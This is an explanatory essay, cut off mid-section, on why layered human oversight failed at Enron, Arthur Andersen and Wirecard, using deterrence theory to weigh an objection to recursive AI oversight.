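# Why layered human oversight failed at Enron, Wirecard and the credit rating agencies, and what that means for judging AI oversight

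## What is oversight of overseers, and what is meant to keep it working?

Most large institutions depend on overseers, people whose job is to check other people's work. An auditor examines a company's accounts, a credit rating agency judges whether a borrower will repay, and a securities regulator polices the markets where investors buy shares and bonds. Overseers make mistakes and sometimes have reasons to ignore problems, so other overseers check them, which is called meta-oversight. For instance, a regulator inspects audit firms, and a parliament questions the regulator.

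Penalties, the fear of losing a good reputation, and reform after scandals are together meant to keep layered oversight working. Oversight failed even though all three were present when Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, when EY and the German regulator BaFin oversaw the payments company Wirecard, and when rating agencies graded American mortgage securities before 2008.

These failures bear on a common objection to recursive AI oversight, in which developers use AI systems to check other AI systems and can add more to check the checkers. The objection is that such a chain deserves no trust because AI overseers lack what keeps human ones in line: they cannot go to prison, lose a livelihood or be shamed into reform by a scandal.

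### The regress problem

The Roman satirist Juvenal, writing about husbands who put their wives under guard, asked who would guard the guards. Plato had earlier taken the opposite view in the *Republic*, where Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) reasoned that if first-level guardians need watching, so do the second-level guardians who watch them, and so on without end. No society has an infinite supply of guardians. The supply goes further if each guardian watches several others, but their capacity to watch can run out too.

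Hurwicz described the difficulty in terms of game theory. An institution's rules set which moves each participant may make and what results from them. A designer can write rules under which nobody gains by switching alone to another permitted move, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. But participants can also make forbidden moves, such as taking a bribe or signing a false report, and the equilibrium doesn't protect against those. Hurwicz defined successful enforcement as making illegal moves less attractive than legal ones in the game people actually play. For enforcement to work on an overseer, approving bad work must leave the overseer worse off than rejecting it.

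He thought the regress could stop in several ways. A device that slashes the tires of drivers who leave a parking lot by the wrong exit needs no guard. Some officials, whom he called intervenors, are honest by conviction and have enough power or standing to discipline those below them. Voters can throw out the supervisors of a corrupt agency. Three guards can stand in a circle, each watching the next. Officials can also act against corruption out of ambition rather than conviction. In one agency, members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials, many of them hoping for promotion, set up a sting operation that ended in arrests.

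These examples vary in strength. Hurwicz himself called his evidence "casual empiricism", and the circle of guards works only if the watching succeeds, since three guards in a circle could instead agree to split the treasure. Still, wherever a person ends the regress in his examples, that person has both a reason to intervene and the power to do it, and an overseer with only one of these is not much use. Voters, for example, want honest officials and can dismiss dishonest ones.

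### What auditors, rating agencies and regulators do

In finance, much of the power to intervene lies with gatekeepers, private firms whose approval others rely on. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should punish people who could stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate, even though they neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. For example, a company that cannot find an auditor to sign its accounts will struggle to sell shares. *Understanding Enron* (Coffee) instead emphasizes reputation. Investors cannot easily verify what a company tells them, so they rely on professionals who stake their own reputations by vouching for it.

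An auditor checks accounts that the company's own managers have prepared. It tests samples of transactions, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, and examines how the managers reached their estimates. Then it issues an opinion. An unqualified opinion states, without reservations, that the accounts fairly present the company's finances; this is reasonable assurance and falls well short of a guarantee. US federal law requires public companies to have an independent accountant do this work. Laby (2006), in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, calls the auditor "the archetypal independent gatekeeper", or at least what ought to be one, and cites a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that an auditor's duty to the public goes beyond its employment by the client. The client pays the bill all the same. (The firm in that case, Arthur Young, later merged into what is now EY.)

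A credit rating is an opinion, usually a letter grade from AAA downward, on how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes. Under the issuer-pays model, which the largest agencies use, the seller of the security pays for the grade. It is harder to hold someone to account for a rating than for an audit. An audit covers a period that has already ended, and later evidence can show that the accounts were false. Because a rating is a forecast, a single default among AAA bonds proves little, and it may take a great many defaults to show that the grades were wrong. The law professor Frank Partnoy, whose criticism the CFA Institute summarizes, argues that ratings carry little information even as they grow more important and valuable. If he is right, customers keep buying ratings for some reason other than accuracy.

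A securities regulator is a public body that sets or applies rules on what companies must disclose, reviews some of their filings, investigates suspected violations, and imposes penalties or asks a court to do so. The US regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Preventing violations is a significant purpose of its enforcement program, as David M. Becker (2012) points out in *What More Can Be Done to Deter Violations of the Federal Securities Laws?*, and success varies even in good conditions. A regulator has no customers to lose, but legislators, courts, the press and the ambitions of its own staff put pressure on it.

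### Three feedbacks and what each requires

Sanction feedback consists of the penalties imposed on an overseer that fails and the deterrence they create. Someone first has to detect the bad work and then trace it to the overseer. Tracing it is hard because a court may conclude that the managers lied and the auditor was one more victim. The penalty also has to reach whoever made the decision, and in American corporate law it seldom does. *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law* (Shapira, 2014) starts from the observation that managers and directors almost never pay for misbehavior out of their own pockets. Scholars have therefore looked to reputation as a deterrent.

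Reputation feedback is the business an overseer loses when clients or the public stop trusting it. In his 2020 book *Law and Reputation*, Shapira breaks the process into revelation, diffusion, certification and attribution. The facts have to come out, reach enough of the people who deal with the firm, be credible, and point to a flaw that those people expect to recur. The firm loses little if they blame a rogue junior employee, but it can lose a great deal if they see a breakdown of its internal checks.

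The audience must also want good oversight, and the paying customer may not. *Compliance Gatekeepers* covers the outside firms that companies hire to design reporting systems and run internal investigations. It describes the buyers of these services as corporate insiders, whose wishes may differ from the public's. An investor who loses faith in a company's auditor can sell the shares but cannot directly dismiss the auditor.

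Penalties and reputation can also work against each other. The vast majority of SEC cases that end in sanctions are settled, according to David Becker. Shapira argues that the SEC and large defendants both have reason to settle quickly for a high sum in exchange for keeping damaging details from the public. The defendant then pays a larger penalty but suffers less damage to its reputation, and may well lose less overall.

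Scandal feedback is public exposure of a failure that leads to new rules or new institutions. It depends on a reaction from an audience with the power to legislate, and that reaction comes after the harm. Reform is therefore too late to deter the overseer that has just failed, but it affects the incentives of later overseers.

### The deterrence condition

A single inequality captures the first two feedbacks. The prospect of punishment deters an overseer from approving bad work if

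**g < p × d × (S + R)**

Here g is the gain from approving the work, such as the fees from a client that would otherwise leave, and p is the probability of exposure. The factor d, between 0 and 1, discounts for delay, since a loss ten years away matters less than one tomorrow. S is the penalty, and R is the lost future business.

The penalty part comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Someone indifferent to risk would therefore compare the gain with the punishment multiplied by the chance of conviction.

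The reputation part comes from *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981), which asks when a firm will keep a promise that no court enforces. A firm that cheats makes a large profit once, while an honest firm makes a smaller one in every period. Honesty is more profitable if the present value of those smaller profits exceeds the one-time gain. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the paper's formula implies that cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the honest profit of a single period. But a firm whose price only just covers the costs it could recover elsewhere has no future profits to lose, so in the model it always cheats. The model also assumes that customers know which firm cheated, tell one another at no cost, and never forget, which in effect sets p at 1.

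Suppose an audit firm stands to gain $20 million by approving a client's false accounts. If the truth comes out, the firm will pay a $30 million penalty and lose business worth $100 million. The chance of exposure is one in four, and exposure would take about five years, so d is roughly 0.8. The expected loss is 0.25 × 0.8 × $130 million, or $26 million, so the firm does better to refuse. Changing one number at a time shows that the margin is thin.

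| Change | Expected loss | Does it deter a $20 million gain? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $26.0 million | Yes |
| Chance of exposure falls to 15 percent | $15.6 million | No |
| Exposure takes about ten years (d = 0.6) | $19.5 million | No |
| Clients do not react (R = 0) | $6.0 million | No |

The partner in charge also has different incentives from the firm. Suppose the partner earns an extra $1 million by keeping the client and bears one two-hundredth of whatever the firm loses. The partner's expected loss is then $130,000. The firm as a whole has good reason to refuse, but the partner does not, unless some penalty falls on the partner directly.

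These quantities change over time. Coffee argues that during the 1990s the expected cost of going along with a client's misconduct fell while the expected benefit rose, and that as a result companies manipulated and later corrected their earnings more. In scandal feedback, new rules can raise p or S, and later decisions can lower them again.

The inequality treats doubling the chance of exposure and doubling the loss as equally effective, which Becker showed to be true only of people indifferent to risk. People who like risk respond more to the chance of punishment, and people who dislike it respond more to the size. The studies he cited, on seven felonies, usually found that the chance of punishment had the stronger effect, though audit partners may respond differently. A firm also can lose no more than it has, so beyond some point heavier penalties cannot make up for a low chance of exposure.

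*Intermediaries Revisited* points out that even the most established certifiers have faced repeated allegations of self-dealing, laxity and collusion. If concern for reputation were a fully effective safeguard, certifiers that depend on repeat business would hardly ever fail.

### Four ways an overseer fails

A deceived overseer does its work competently but is fooled by forged documents or lying witnesses. A careless overseer skips work that would have uncovered the problem. A compromised overseer knows or suspects the truth but approves anyway because it gains by doing so. A powerless overseer may see the problem clearly but lack the legal authority, access or staff to act.

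The inequality fits the compromised overseer best. It also covers the careless one if g includes the cost of the work left undone. It is much less useful in the other two cases. Heavier penalties might push an overseer to look harder for forgeries, but they won't help if it has already looked as hard as it can, and punishing a regulator for not using powers it never had achieves nothing.

Real failures do not always fit under one heading. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes gatekeepers who deliberately ignore signs of wrongdoing, so their carelessness has a motive. It also notes that several gatekeepers usually work on a large transaction, and that the wrongdoing may become visible only when they pool what they know. Laby adds the problem of unconscious bias. An adviser whose role is to promote a client's aims may come to see the client's conduct as acceptable without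 ever weighing fees against penalties, and a larger penalty has little effect on a choice the adviser doesn't notice making. He expects this bias to affect auditors less than lawyers, because an auditor's role calls for independence from the client. After a scandal, an overseer has a strong incentive to say that it was deceived, and testing that claim requires evidence of what it knew at the time and what it could have done.

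## How did Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron pass every check on the auditor?

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, ranked as the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Arthur Andersen, the fifth-largest accounting firm, had given Enron's accounts unqualified opinions year after year. Several layers of oversight were supposed to catch a bad opinion. Inside Andersen, a second partner and a group of accounting specialists could question the audit team. Enron's board had an audit committee. A rival firm inspected Andersen's work, the Public Oversight Board (POB) oversaw the inspection, and the SEC was the final check. Documents that Congress later subpoenaed show fairly precisely what most of these people knew before the collapse.

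### What was wrong with the accounts

Much of the trouble came from special purpose entities, separate companies or partnerships that a business sets up for one limited job, such as holding a power plant. If an outsider really owns and controls the entity, the business can leave the entity's debts off its own balance sheet. The rule at the time required an independent investor to put in at least 3 percent of the entity's capital and to control the entity, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002).

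Enron had a strong reason to want this treatment, because its trading business needed large lines of credit and therefore a good credit rating. The rating agencies looked at its debts and at how steady its profits were. In October 2000 managers told a board committee that Enron had $60 billion in assets. About $27 billion of that was held in affiliates outside the company's accounts, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

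Some of these entities failed the test. In 1997 a new entity, Chewco, bought out the outside investor in an older one with the help of loan guarantees from Enron. Michael Kopper, an Enron employee, managed Chewco and had money in it, so it was not independent of Enron. In 1999 Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, and ran them while they did business with Enron. A special committee of Enron's board, chaired by William Powers, investigated these dealings and published its findings, the Powers Report, in February 2002. In the section on oversight, reproduced in *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002), Powers and fellow committee member Raymond Troubh concluded that the board should never have approved a conflict of interest that took so many controls to manage.

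The oddest entities were four called the Raptors, which sold Enron hedges. A hedge is a contract under which someone else pays if an investment loses value. Each Raptor started with $30 million from LJM2, and its only other assets were Enron shares and contracts for Enron shares. Within six months it had paid LJM2 about $40 million, which left it with little besides Enron stock.

If a hedged investment lost $100 million, the Raptor owed Enron that amount and could pay only with shares that Enron had supplied. Enron was no better off, but its income statement showed the loss as covered. If Enron's share price had also halved, the Raptor needed twice as many shares to pay. The Powers committee concluded that "Enron was hedging risk with itself." In 2001 the share price and the value of the investments fell together, and Enron shut the Raptors down.

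Enron had also misrecorded the shares it gave them in return for IOUs. It counted the IOUs as an asset, which raised its reported shareholder equity, when it should have deducted them from equity. In October 2001 Enron had to reverse $1.2 billion.

On November 8, 2001, Enron restated its accounts for 1997 through 2000 and the first half of 2001, mainly to include entities it had wrongly left out. *The Rise and Fall of Enron* (Journal of Accountancy, 2002) reports that the restatement added $591 million in losses over the four years and $628 million in liabilities at the end of 2000. The restatement also included corrections that Andersen had proposed in those years. Enron had dismissed them as immaterial, and Andersen had signed off on the accounts without them.

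### The audit team and the checks inside Andersen

David Duncan, a partner in Andersen's Houston office, took charge of the Enron work in 1997. His team filled a floor at Enron all year round. Besides the audit, the team did internal auditing and consulting for Enron, and it advised on structures it then had to audit. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, and the Powers committee found that Andersen had advised on the Raptors at every step from creation to termination.

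The audit team knew Enron was a risky client. Andersen's yearly risk analysis put Enron in the "maximum" category in 1999 and 2000, partly because of "form over substance transactions". Duncan and four other partners signed the 2000 analysis.

On February 5, 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email that one of them, Michael Jones, wrote the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from LJM, and how much Enron was keeping off its balance sheet. They also discussed the profits Enron booked on the estimated value of long-term contracts, which Jones called "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep Enron because, Jones wrote, Andersen seemed to have the right people and processes to manage the risk.

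The partners also discussed fees. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, and Fox News reported that the partners estimated the fees could reach $100 million a year. Jones's email does not prove that the fees decided the matter. But by then suspicions about Enron had spread well beyond Duncan's team, and the firm's leaders in effect judged them acceptable.

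The profession's rules also required a second partner, called the concurring partner, to review a public company's audit before the firm issued its opinion. This review did not stop Andersen from issuing its opinion on any of the four years that Enron later restated. Until 2002 the rule did not cover quarterly figures.

The most serious resistance came from Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions. One of its members, Carl Bass, began objecting to Enron's methods in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. That December he wrote to a superior in Chicago about one transaction, "I do not know if he knows how much we cannot support this." In 2000 Enron wanted to book a $50 million gain on a deal with the video chain Blockbuster. Bass and his superior had doubts, but Bass later recalled in an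 email that "the client's proposed accounting nonetheless was sustained." At least in that case, the people closer to the client could ignore the specialists' advice.

Bass also objected to the Raptors, which he understood were hiding a $100 million loss on an internet investment. Fox News' *Andersen whistleblower was removed* describes how the Houston team wrote memos recording his support for aspects of the Raptors that he had opposed, and corrected them only in the fall of 2001. Anyone who checked the file before then would have found the specialist's approval in it.

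Enron's managers disliked Bass and complained about him to Duncan. A handwritten note by an Andersen executive reads "Client sees need to replace Carl." Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, visited Enron's headquarters in February 2001. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Andersen removed Bass from his Enron role in March, at Enron's request. Bass wrote that he was puzzled how Enron knew he had been consulted on the Raptors, since he had never raised them with Enron himself. A standards group is useful mainly because it is independent of the client, and Andersen's group lost that independence once Enron could find out who was objecting and have him replaced.

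### Enron's audit committee

Andersen gave a limited warning to the audit committee, the part of Enron's board that dealt with the auditor. At a 90-minute meeting in London on February 7, 1999, Duncan gave the members a one-page sheet that rated several areas of Enron's accounting as high risk. He wrote in his notes for the meeting that Andersen was "on board" with the practices but that many of them "push limits". Thomas Bauer, another partner who was there, later confirmed through his lawyer that Duncan had told the committee this. Andersen did not propose any change, and no director objected or asked for a second opinion. Similar briefings followed once or twice a year, including one on February 12, 2001, a week after the fourteen partners had met.

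The directors remembered these briefings differently. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman and a former accounting professor, testified that when members asked Andersen how it felt about the transactions, "the usual expression was one of comfort." Other directors said they were shocked that Andersen had never passed on its many worries. Both accounts are probably partly right. Andersen told the committee that the accounting was risky but that the firm stood behind it, and the directors seem to have listened mainly to the second part. They could easily have asked for more, but none of the audit committee members whom the subcommittee interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen.

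The board also treated Andersen's involvement as a reason not to look harder. When its finance committee considered the first Raptor in May 2000, the members saw a list of risks with "accounting scrutiny" at the top. The listed remedy was that Enron's chief accounting officer and Andersen had reviewed the transaction. Notes from the meeting indicate that someone also told the members that the hedge did not transfer economic risk, even though that is the sole purpose of a hedge. Powers and Troubh thought the directors were entitled to rely on Andersen but should have asked many more questions. The Senate subcommittee was harsher and found that the board had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting.

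The audit committee formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year and never saw a problem. At a hearing in May 2002, Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said he had not, and that an auditor who did "would not last very long".

### Deloitte's peer review

Firms that audited public companies had to undergo a peer review by another firm every three years. Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems, then reviewed it again in 2001.

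A peer review tests an audit firm's system of quality control. The reviewers check whether the firm has sensible policies on matters such as training, supervision and consultation, then examine a sample of audits to see whether staff follow them. A clean result means reasonable assurance that the system is sound. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) explains that such a result gives no assurance about any individual audit, or that none of the firm's clients will have to restate their accounts. Peer review was therefore not designed to judge whether Andersen had been right about Enron.

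Deloitte had almost finished its review of Andersen when Enron announced that it would restate its accounts. The two firms' closing meeting was less than a week away. Deloitte decided to do more work, and Andersen also asked for more. Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* reported that Berardino called extending the review to Houston "the right thing to do".

Deloitte's original sample had not included the Houston office. Its reviewers now went there and examined a selection of audits. In Houston and three other offices, they checked how Andersen's staff had handled the subjects of the restatement: special purpose entities, shares issued in return for IOUs, energy trading contracts, dealings with related parties, and corrections that Andersen had allowed clients to waive. They also read Andersen's policies and training materials on these subjects. Someone who checked the Enron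 files for the same subjects would have had a good chance of finding the problems.

But Deloitte did not open the Enron files. Under the profession's standards, a peer review typically leaves out any audit that is the subject of a lawsuit, and the announcement that sent Deloitte to Houston had also soon led investors to sue Andersen over Enron.

In January 2002, Andersen announced the result of what it called "the most extensive peer review in the firm's history". Deloitte had reviewed 240 audits for the year ended August 31, 2001, and had found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte gave this clean opinion despite several criticisms. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* lists weak documentation on some audits, shortcomings in the letters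 in which clients' managers confirm what they have told the auditor, and problems in communicating with audit committees, which Enron's directors would soon complain about too.

Deloitte may well have been right to pass Andersen by the standards of its review. Andersen had a procedure for rating risky clients, a meeting to decide whether to keep them, and a group of specialists to consult. All three produced warnings about Enron, which partners overrode. A reviewer who checks that the procedures exist and that staff carry them out could reasonably pass such a firm. The removal of Bass and the false memos were failures of the system itself, but the evidence of them was in Andersen's work on Enron.

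There were reasons to distrust peer review more generally. The Big Five firms reviewed one another. While Deloitte was reviewing Andersen, KPMG was reviewing Ernst & Young. SEC staff had drafted a report finding that reviews of the Big Five often contained major mistakes, and that the final assessments often ignored mistakes. According to CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), which relied on a *Wall Street Journal* article, the draft "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt became SEC chairman in August 2001. An expert panel had recommended in 2000 that peer reviewers treat the POB, rather than the firm under review, as their primary client, but the profession's peer review committee refused.

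The Enron audits were meant to go to another of the profession's bodies, the Quality Control Inquiry Committee, which looked into alleged audit failures. It did not meet the people who had done the audit, only occasionally read their working papers, and could not compel anyone to hand over documents. By the spring of 2002, its staff had analyzed the complaints against Andersen, but the committee had not yet met with the firm about Enron.

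### The Public Oversight Board

The POB's staff spent about 700 hours watching Deloitte's review of Andersen. They read the working papers, visited most of the offices Deloitte visited, and attended the closing meetings with the Houston office and with Andersen's senior management. They agreed with the clean result, but they were checking whether Deloitte had done its review properly, and that review left out Enron.

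The POB was created in 1977 and had five members. Its chairman, Charles Bowsher, had run Congress's audit office for fifteen years and had been an Andersen partner for ten years before that. The board was formally independent because it set its own budget and appointed its own members, but its money came from dues that audit firms paid to a section of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's trade association.

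In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, asked the POB to investigate whether the firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients, which include limits on partners' investments in companies the firm audits, and the POB agreed. Two weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations, and there was public concern that the other large firms might have just as many.

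On May 3, 2000, the trade association's section told the POB that it would not pay for these special reviews, and the work stopped. Melvin Laird, a former secretary of defense and the POB's longest-serving member, called this "the worst incident in my 17 years" there. In June the SEC and the five largest firms agreed that the POB should carry out more limited reviews instead. The POB asked the firms for documents in July 2001. By mid-January 2002 it still did not have them, and months of talks had not produced a confidentiality agreement. This is the POB's own account, and the firms may have had legitimate worries about who would see the material. But 21 months after the funding was cut, the POB had not completed any of these reviews.

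On January 17, 2002, Pitt proposed a new body to regulate auditors. The SEC had been discussing the idea with the profession for some time, and the POB had asked to take part and had been left out. Three days later its members voted to dissolve the board, which closed on May 1. They compared the decision to that of an auditor who resigns from a client because it can no longer do the job. They also worried that the public would be misled if the POB appeared to go on overseeing the profession when it could not. (Congress created a different regulator that summer, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.)

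A fully funded POB probably would not have caught Enron, because the blocked reviews were about independence rules that still permitted most of the consulting Andersen sold to Enron. The episode is better evidence of the firms' power over their overseers. The firms stopped an inspection of themselves by refusing to pay for it, and the SEC settled for a smaller one.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission

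The SEC relies entirely on private auditors to make sure that companies' financial statements follow accounting rules. The last Enron annual report its staff reviewed was for 1997. They sent Enron 15 comments, few of which had much to do with the later scandal. They finished the review in February 1999, before LJM1, LJM2 and the Raptors existed.

The staff aimed to review each company's annual report once every three years, counting from the end of the previous review, so Enron was not due again until 2002. They also told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that their screening criteria would not have picked out Enron's report for 2000. In August 2001, after critical press coverage, they marked Enron's next annual report for review, but Enron never filed that report, which was due in April 2002.

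The committee's staff thought an earlier SEC review might have helped. A footnote in Enron's report for 2000 disclosed deals with an unnamed "related party", which was LJM2. In one of them, Enron sold unused fiber-optic cable for $100 million and booked a $67 million profit. Everyone the staff consulted, including people at the SEC, agreed that related-party deals are often a sign of trouble and generally deserve further questions. But the footnote was close to unreadable, and nothing in the SEC's earlier comments suggests that its reviewers would have pushed very hard. A review in 2001 would have given them only a chance to find the problem.

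In June 2000 the SEC also proposed to bar audit firms from much of the consulting they did for audit clients. The profession and members of Congress objected strongly, and the rule the SEC adopted that November mainly required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, sent one of the letters opposing the proposal. Duncan later testified that he and an Andersen lobbyist had got Lay to write it.

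### Andersen's defense and the reply

Andersen answered the Powers Report on the day of its release. Writing for the firm in *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, Andrews (2002) blamed the collapse on bad business decisions by Enron's managers and board. Andersen admitted one error of judgment, about whether a single entity belonged on Enron's books. Andrews wrote that Enron had withheld critical information about other partnerships. He maintained that Andersen had told the audit committee about every aspect of the audit and had done its work rigorously and to professional standards. In a television interview that CFO reported, Berardino said Enron brought in only "a fraction of 1 percent" of the firm's fees.

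Andrews also dismissed the Powers Report as a self-review, with some justification, because one of the committee's three members, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the finance committee that considered the Raptors. The report does state that the passages judging the board are the views of the other two members, Powers and Troubh, alone. The two sides also disagreed about who had refused to talk. The Powers Report states that Andersen would not let its people be interviewed, which Andrews called "completely false".

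The claim of deception is believable for Chewco. Powers and Troubh found no evidence that any director, except possibly Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, knew of Kopper's role there. Enron may well have kept it from Andersen too.

It is much weaker for the Raptors. The Powers committee concluded that Andersen had failed to meet its professional responsibilities, and the Senate investigators, who had no stake in protecting Enron's directors, also found that Andersen knew how risky the accounting was. Andersen had advised on the Raptors from the start and had recommended the method of recording the shares that it later decided broke the rules. Carelessness could explain that mistake, but not why the firm went on accepting the Raptors after Bass had objected to them, or why it took him off the account.

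## How did Wirecard's accounts get past EY, the accounting panel and BaFin?

EY, which audited the German payments company Wirecard, can claim more plausibly than Andersen that it was deceived. On June 16, 2020, it told Wirecard that the banks had said documents confirming €1.9 billion in cash were forgeries. Wirecard filed for insolvency nine days later. But journalists had publicly questioned Wirecard's accounts for five years, and EY had kept issuing unqualified opinions on them. A private accounting panel, the regulator BaFin, an audit watchdog and the finance ministry were also responsible for checking Wirecard or the people who checked it, and none exposed the fraud.

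### The third-party business

Wirecard started in 1999 and processed online payments for gambling and pornography sites before growing into a large financial services provider, according to DW's *Wirecard*. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies.

When a shopper pays by card, a licensed company called an acquirer collects the money and passes it to the merchant, less a fee. Wirecard owned a bank that could do this in Europe. Elsewhere it had no license, so it said it referred merchants to partner companies and shared the fees with them. This was its third-party acquiring business, and the three largest partners were in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines.

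KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned from this rival of EY, explains how the money supposedly moved. If a merchant paid €10 in fees and the partner kept €6, Wirecard recorded €10 of revenue, €6 of costs and a €4 claim on the partner. The partner settled most such claims by paying into an escrow account held by a trustee. The escrow money secured Wirecard's promise to cover any losses the partner suffered, for instance when shoppers got their money back.

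Wirecard could therefore report large profits and growing cash while very little money reached accounts it controlled. From 2016 to 2018 the partners supposedly paid about €1 billion into escrow. KPMG could verify only €85 million in payments to accounts at Wirecard's own bank, all from two of the partners. Wirecard also gave those two partners unsecured credit lines of €250 million, so they may well have received more from Wirecard than they were shown to have paid it.

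The business was much too big for an auditor to treat as minor. In the first half of 2018 it supplied about €460 million of Wirecard's €898 million in sales. Its gross profit of about €250 million was slightly more than the whole group's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. These figures come from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)'s *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), which examined how the German authorities handled Wirecard.

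### What EY accepted as evidence

The trustee confirmed the escrow balances every quarter, giving one total for each Wirecard subsidiary and no list of payments. Wirecard then adjusted its books to match. KPMG found no difference between the books and the balances the trustee had confirmed to EY, but Wirecard's adjustments made a difference very unlikely.

A statement from the bank would have been an independent check. KPMG considered bank statements "absolutely necessary" but received none for 2016 to 2018. Wirecard said this was because the trustee had quit in late 2019 and no longer answered its requests. KPMG had also inspected documents at EY's offices, so it would probably have found any statements EY held. KPMG also saw no evidence that Wirecard had checked the trustee's reliability before trusting it with about €1 billion.

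An Asian law firm recommended by the first trustee took over the escrow accounts, and the money supposedly moved to two other banks. KPMG saw copies of statements for four accounts, but none mentioned Wirecard. An employee at a branch of one bank told KPMG that the money belonged to Wirecard, and EY gave KPMG scanned confirmations from both banks. KPMG wanted confirmation directly from the bank departments that handled such inquiries, but could not get it in time because of the pandemic. After six months, KPMG could not determine whether the 2016 to 2018 revenues existed.

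Wirecard presented this result as good news. On April 28, it told investors in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of forged accounts. Five days later, it claimed in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the revenues had passed an annual audit, and listed contracts and balance confirmations as proof. KPMG did agree that a forensic investigation sometimes demands more evidence than an audit, but asking a bank whether it holds a client's money is an ordinary step in an audit.

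Wirecard had said that no formal minutes existed of the meetings in 2016 and 2017 at which its staff checked the partners' figures. But KPMG recorded that EY handed over minutes of those meetings on April 23, 2020, four days before KPMG finished. KPMG drew no conclusion from the discrepancy.

An inquiry by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, later appointed Martin Wambach of the accounting firm Rödl & Partner to examine EY's work. His team reviewed 90 gigabytes of data, including 40,000 emails. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* reports that he found serious shortcomings in the audits for 2014 to 2016. EY had missed signs of fraud, had not fully applied professional guidelines, and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions. For 2018, he found that the data EY used was too coarse to check individual transactions.

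Some of the warning signs were visible without access to a bank. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released* mentions Wirecard's unusually close links to its Asian partners, and high and rising margins in a business that added less value than Wirecard's core one. BNN Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard audits faulted by German parliament investigator* reports that EY raised about 20 issues in its audit for 2016, some of which had a substantial effect on the accounts, and signed off anyway.

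These are press accounts of a report that was long secret. It drew on more than 150 internal EY documents and was classified under German law, and a federal court rejected an attempt by members of parliament to force publication of the full version, according to City A.M.'s *German MPs fail in bid to publish ‘dynamite’ report on EY’s Wirecard audits*. EY maintains that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. On the available evidence, it was both deceived and careless. Someone did forge the confirmations, but the forgeries of 2020 do not explain why EY had accepted so little evidence in earlier years.

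### What each German authority could demand

The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) was the first tier of official checks on company accounts, and BaFin was the second. APAS, the audit watchdog, oversaw EY, and the finance ministry oversaw BaFin.

| Body | What it could demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FREP | Documents and answers from companies that agreed to an examination | Needed the company's consent to contact its auditor, and could not question banks or customers |
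| BaFin | Documents from a company, its staff and its auditor, and access to their premises | Could take over an examination only in certain cases, and could not demand account information from banks |
| APAS | Evidence from audit firms about their work | Could not tell FREP or BaFin that an auditor had broken audit rules |
| Finance ministry | Reports from BaFin | Depended largely on what BaFin knew |

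FREP was a private association founded in 2005, and companies took part in its examinations voluntarily. They refused in only 33 of 1,537 cases over 15 years. FREP believed that companies discussed problems more openly with experienced professionals who could not punish them. This is plausible for honest mistakes, but when top managers were suspected of fraud, FREP had to ask those same managers for the evidence.

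BaFin could ask FREP to examine a company and could choose the topics, but then it had to wait for the result. It could take over if the company refused to cooperate or rejected the findings. It could also step in if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, but ESMA found that BaFin never had precise enough information about the Wirecard examinations to judge whether such doubts were justified. When a company accepted FREP's conclusions, BaFin received the result but not the file.

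The two bodies also disagreed about who should deal with fraud, which they had discussed at a meeting on October 1, 2015. FREP thought they had agreed that the system was not designed to investigate suspected crimes. BaFin understood only that neither of them could investigate such crimes fully, and that FREP still had to examine the accounts. FREP later argued that BaFin could have taken over the case if it expected fraud, and BaFin answered that the law did not allow this.

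Public prosecutors had criminal investigation powers, and FREP and BaFin both had to notify them of any suspected crime. Both bodies thought they needed specific evidence first. Much of that evidence would have had to come from banks and other outsiders, and neither body could compel them to answer in an accounting case.

### The warnings of 2015 to 2018

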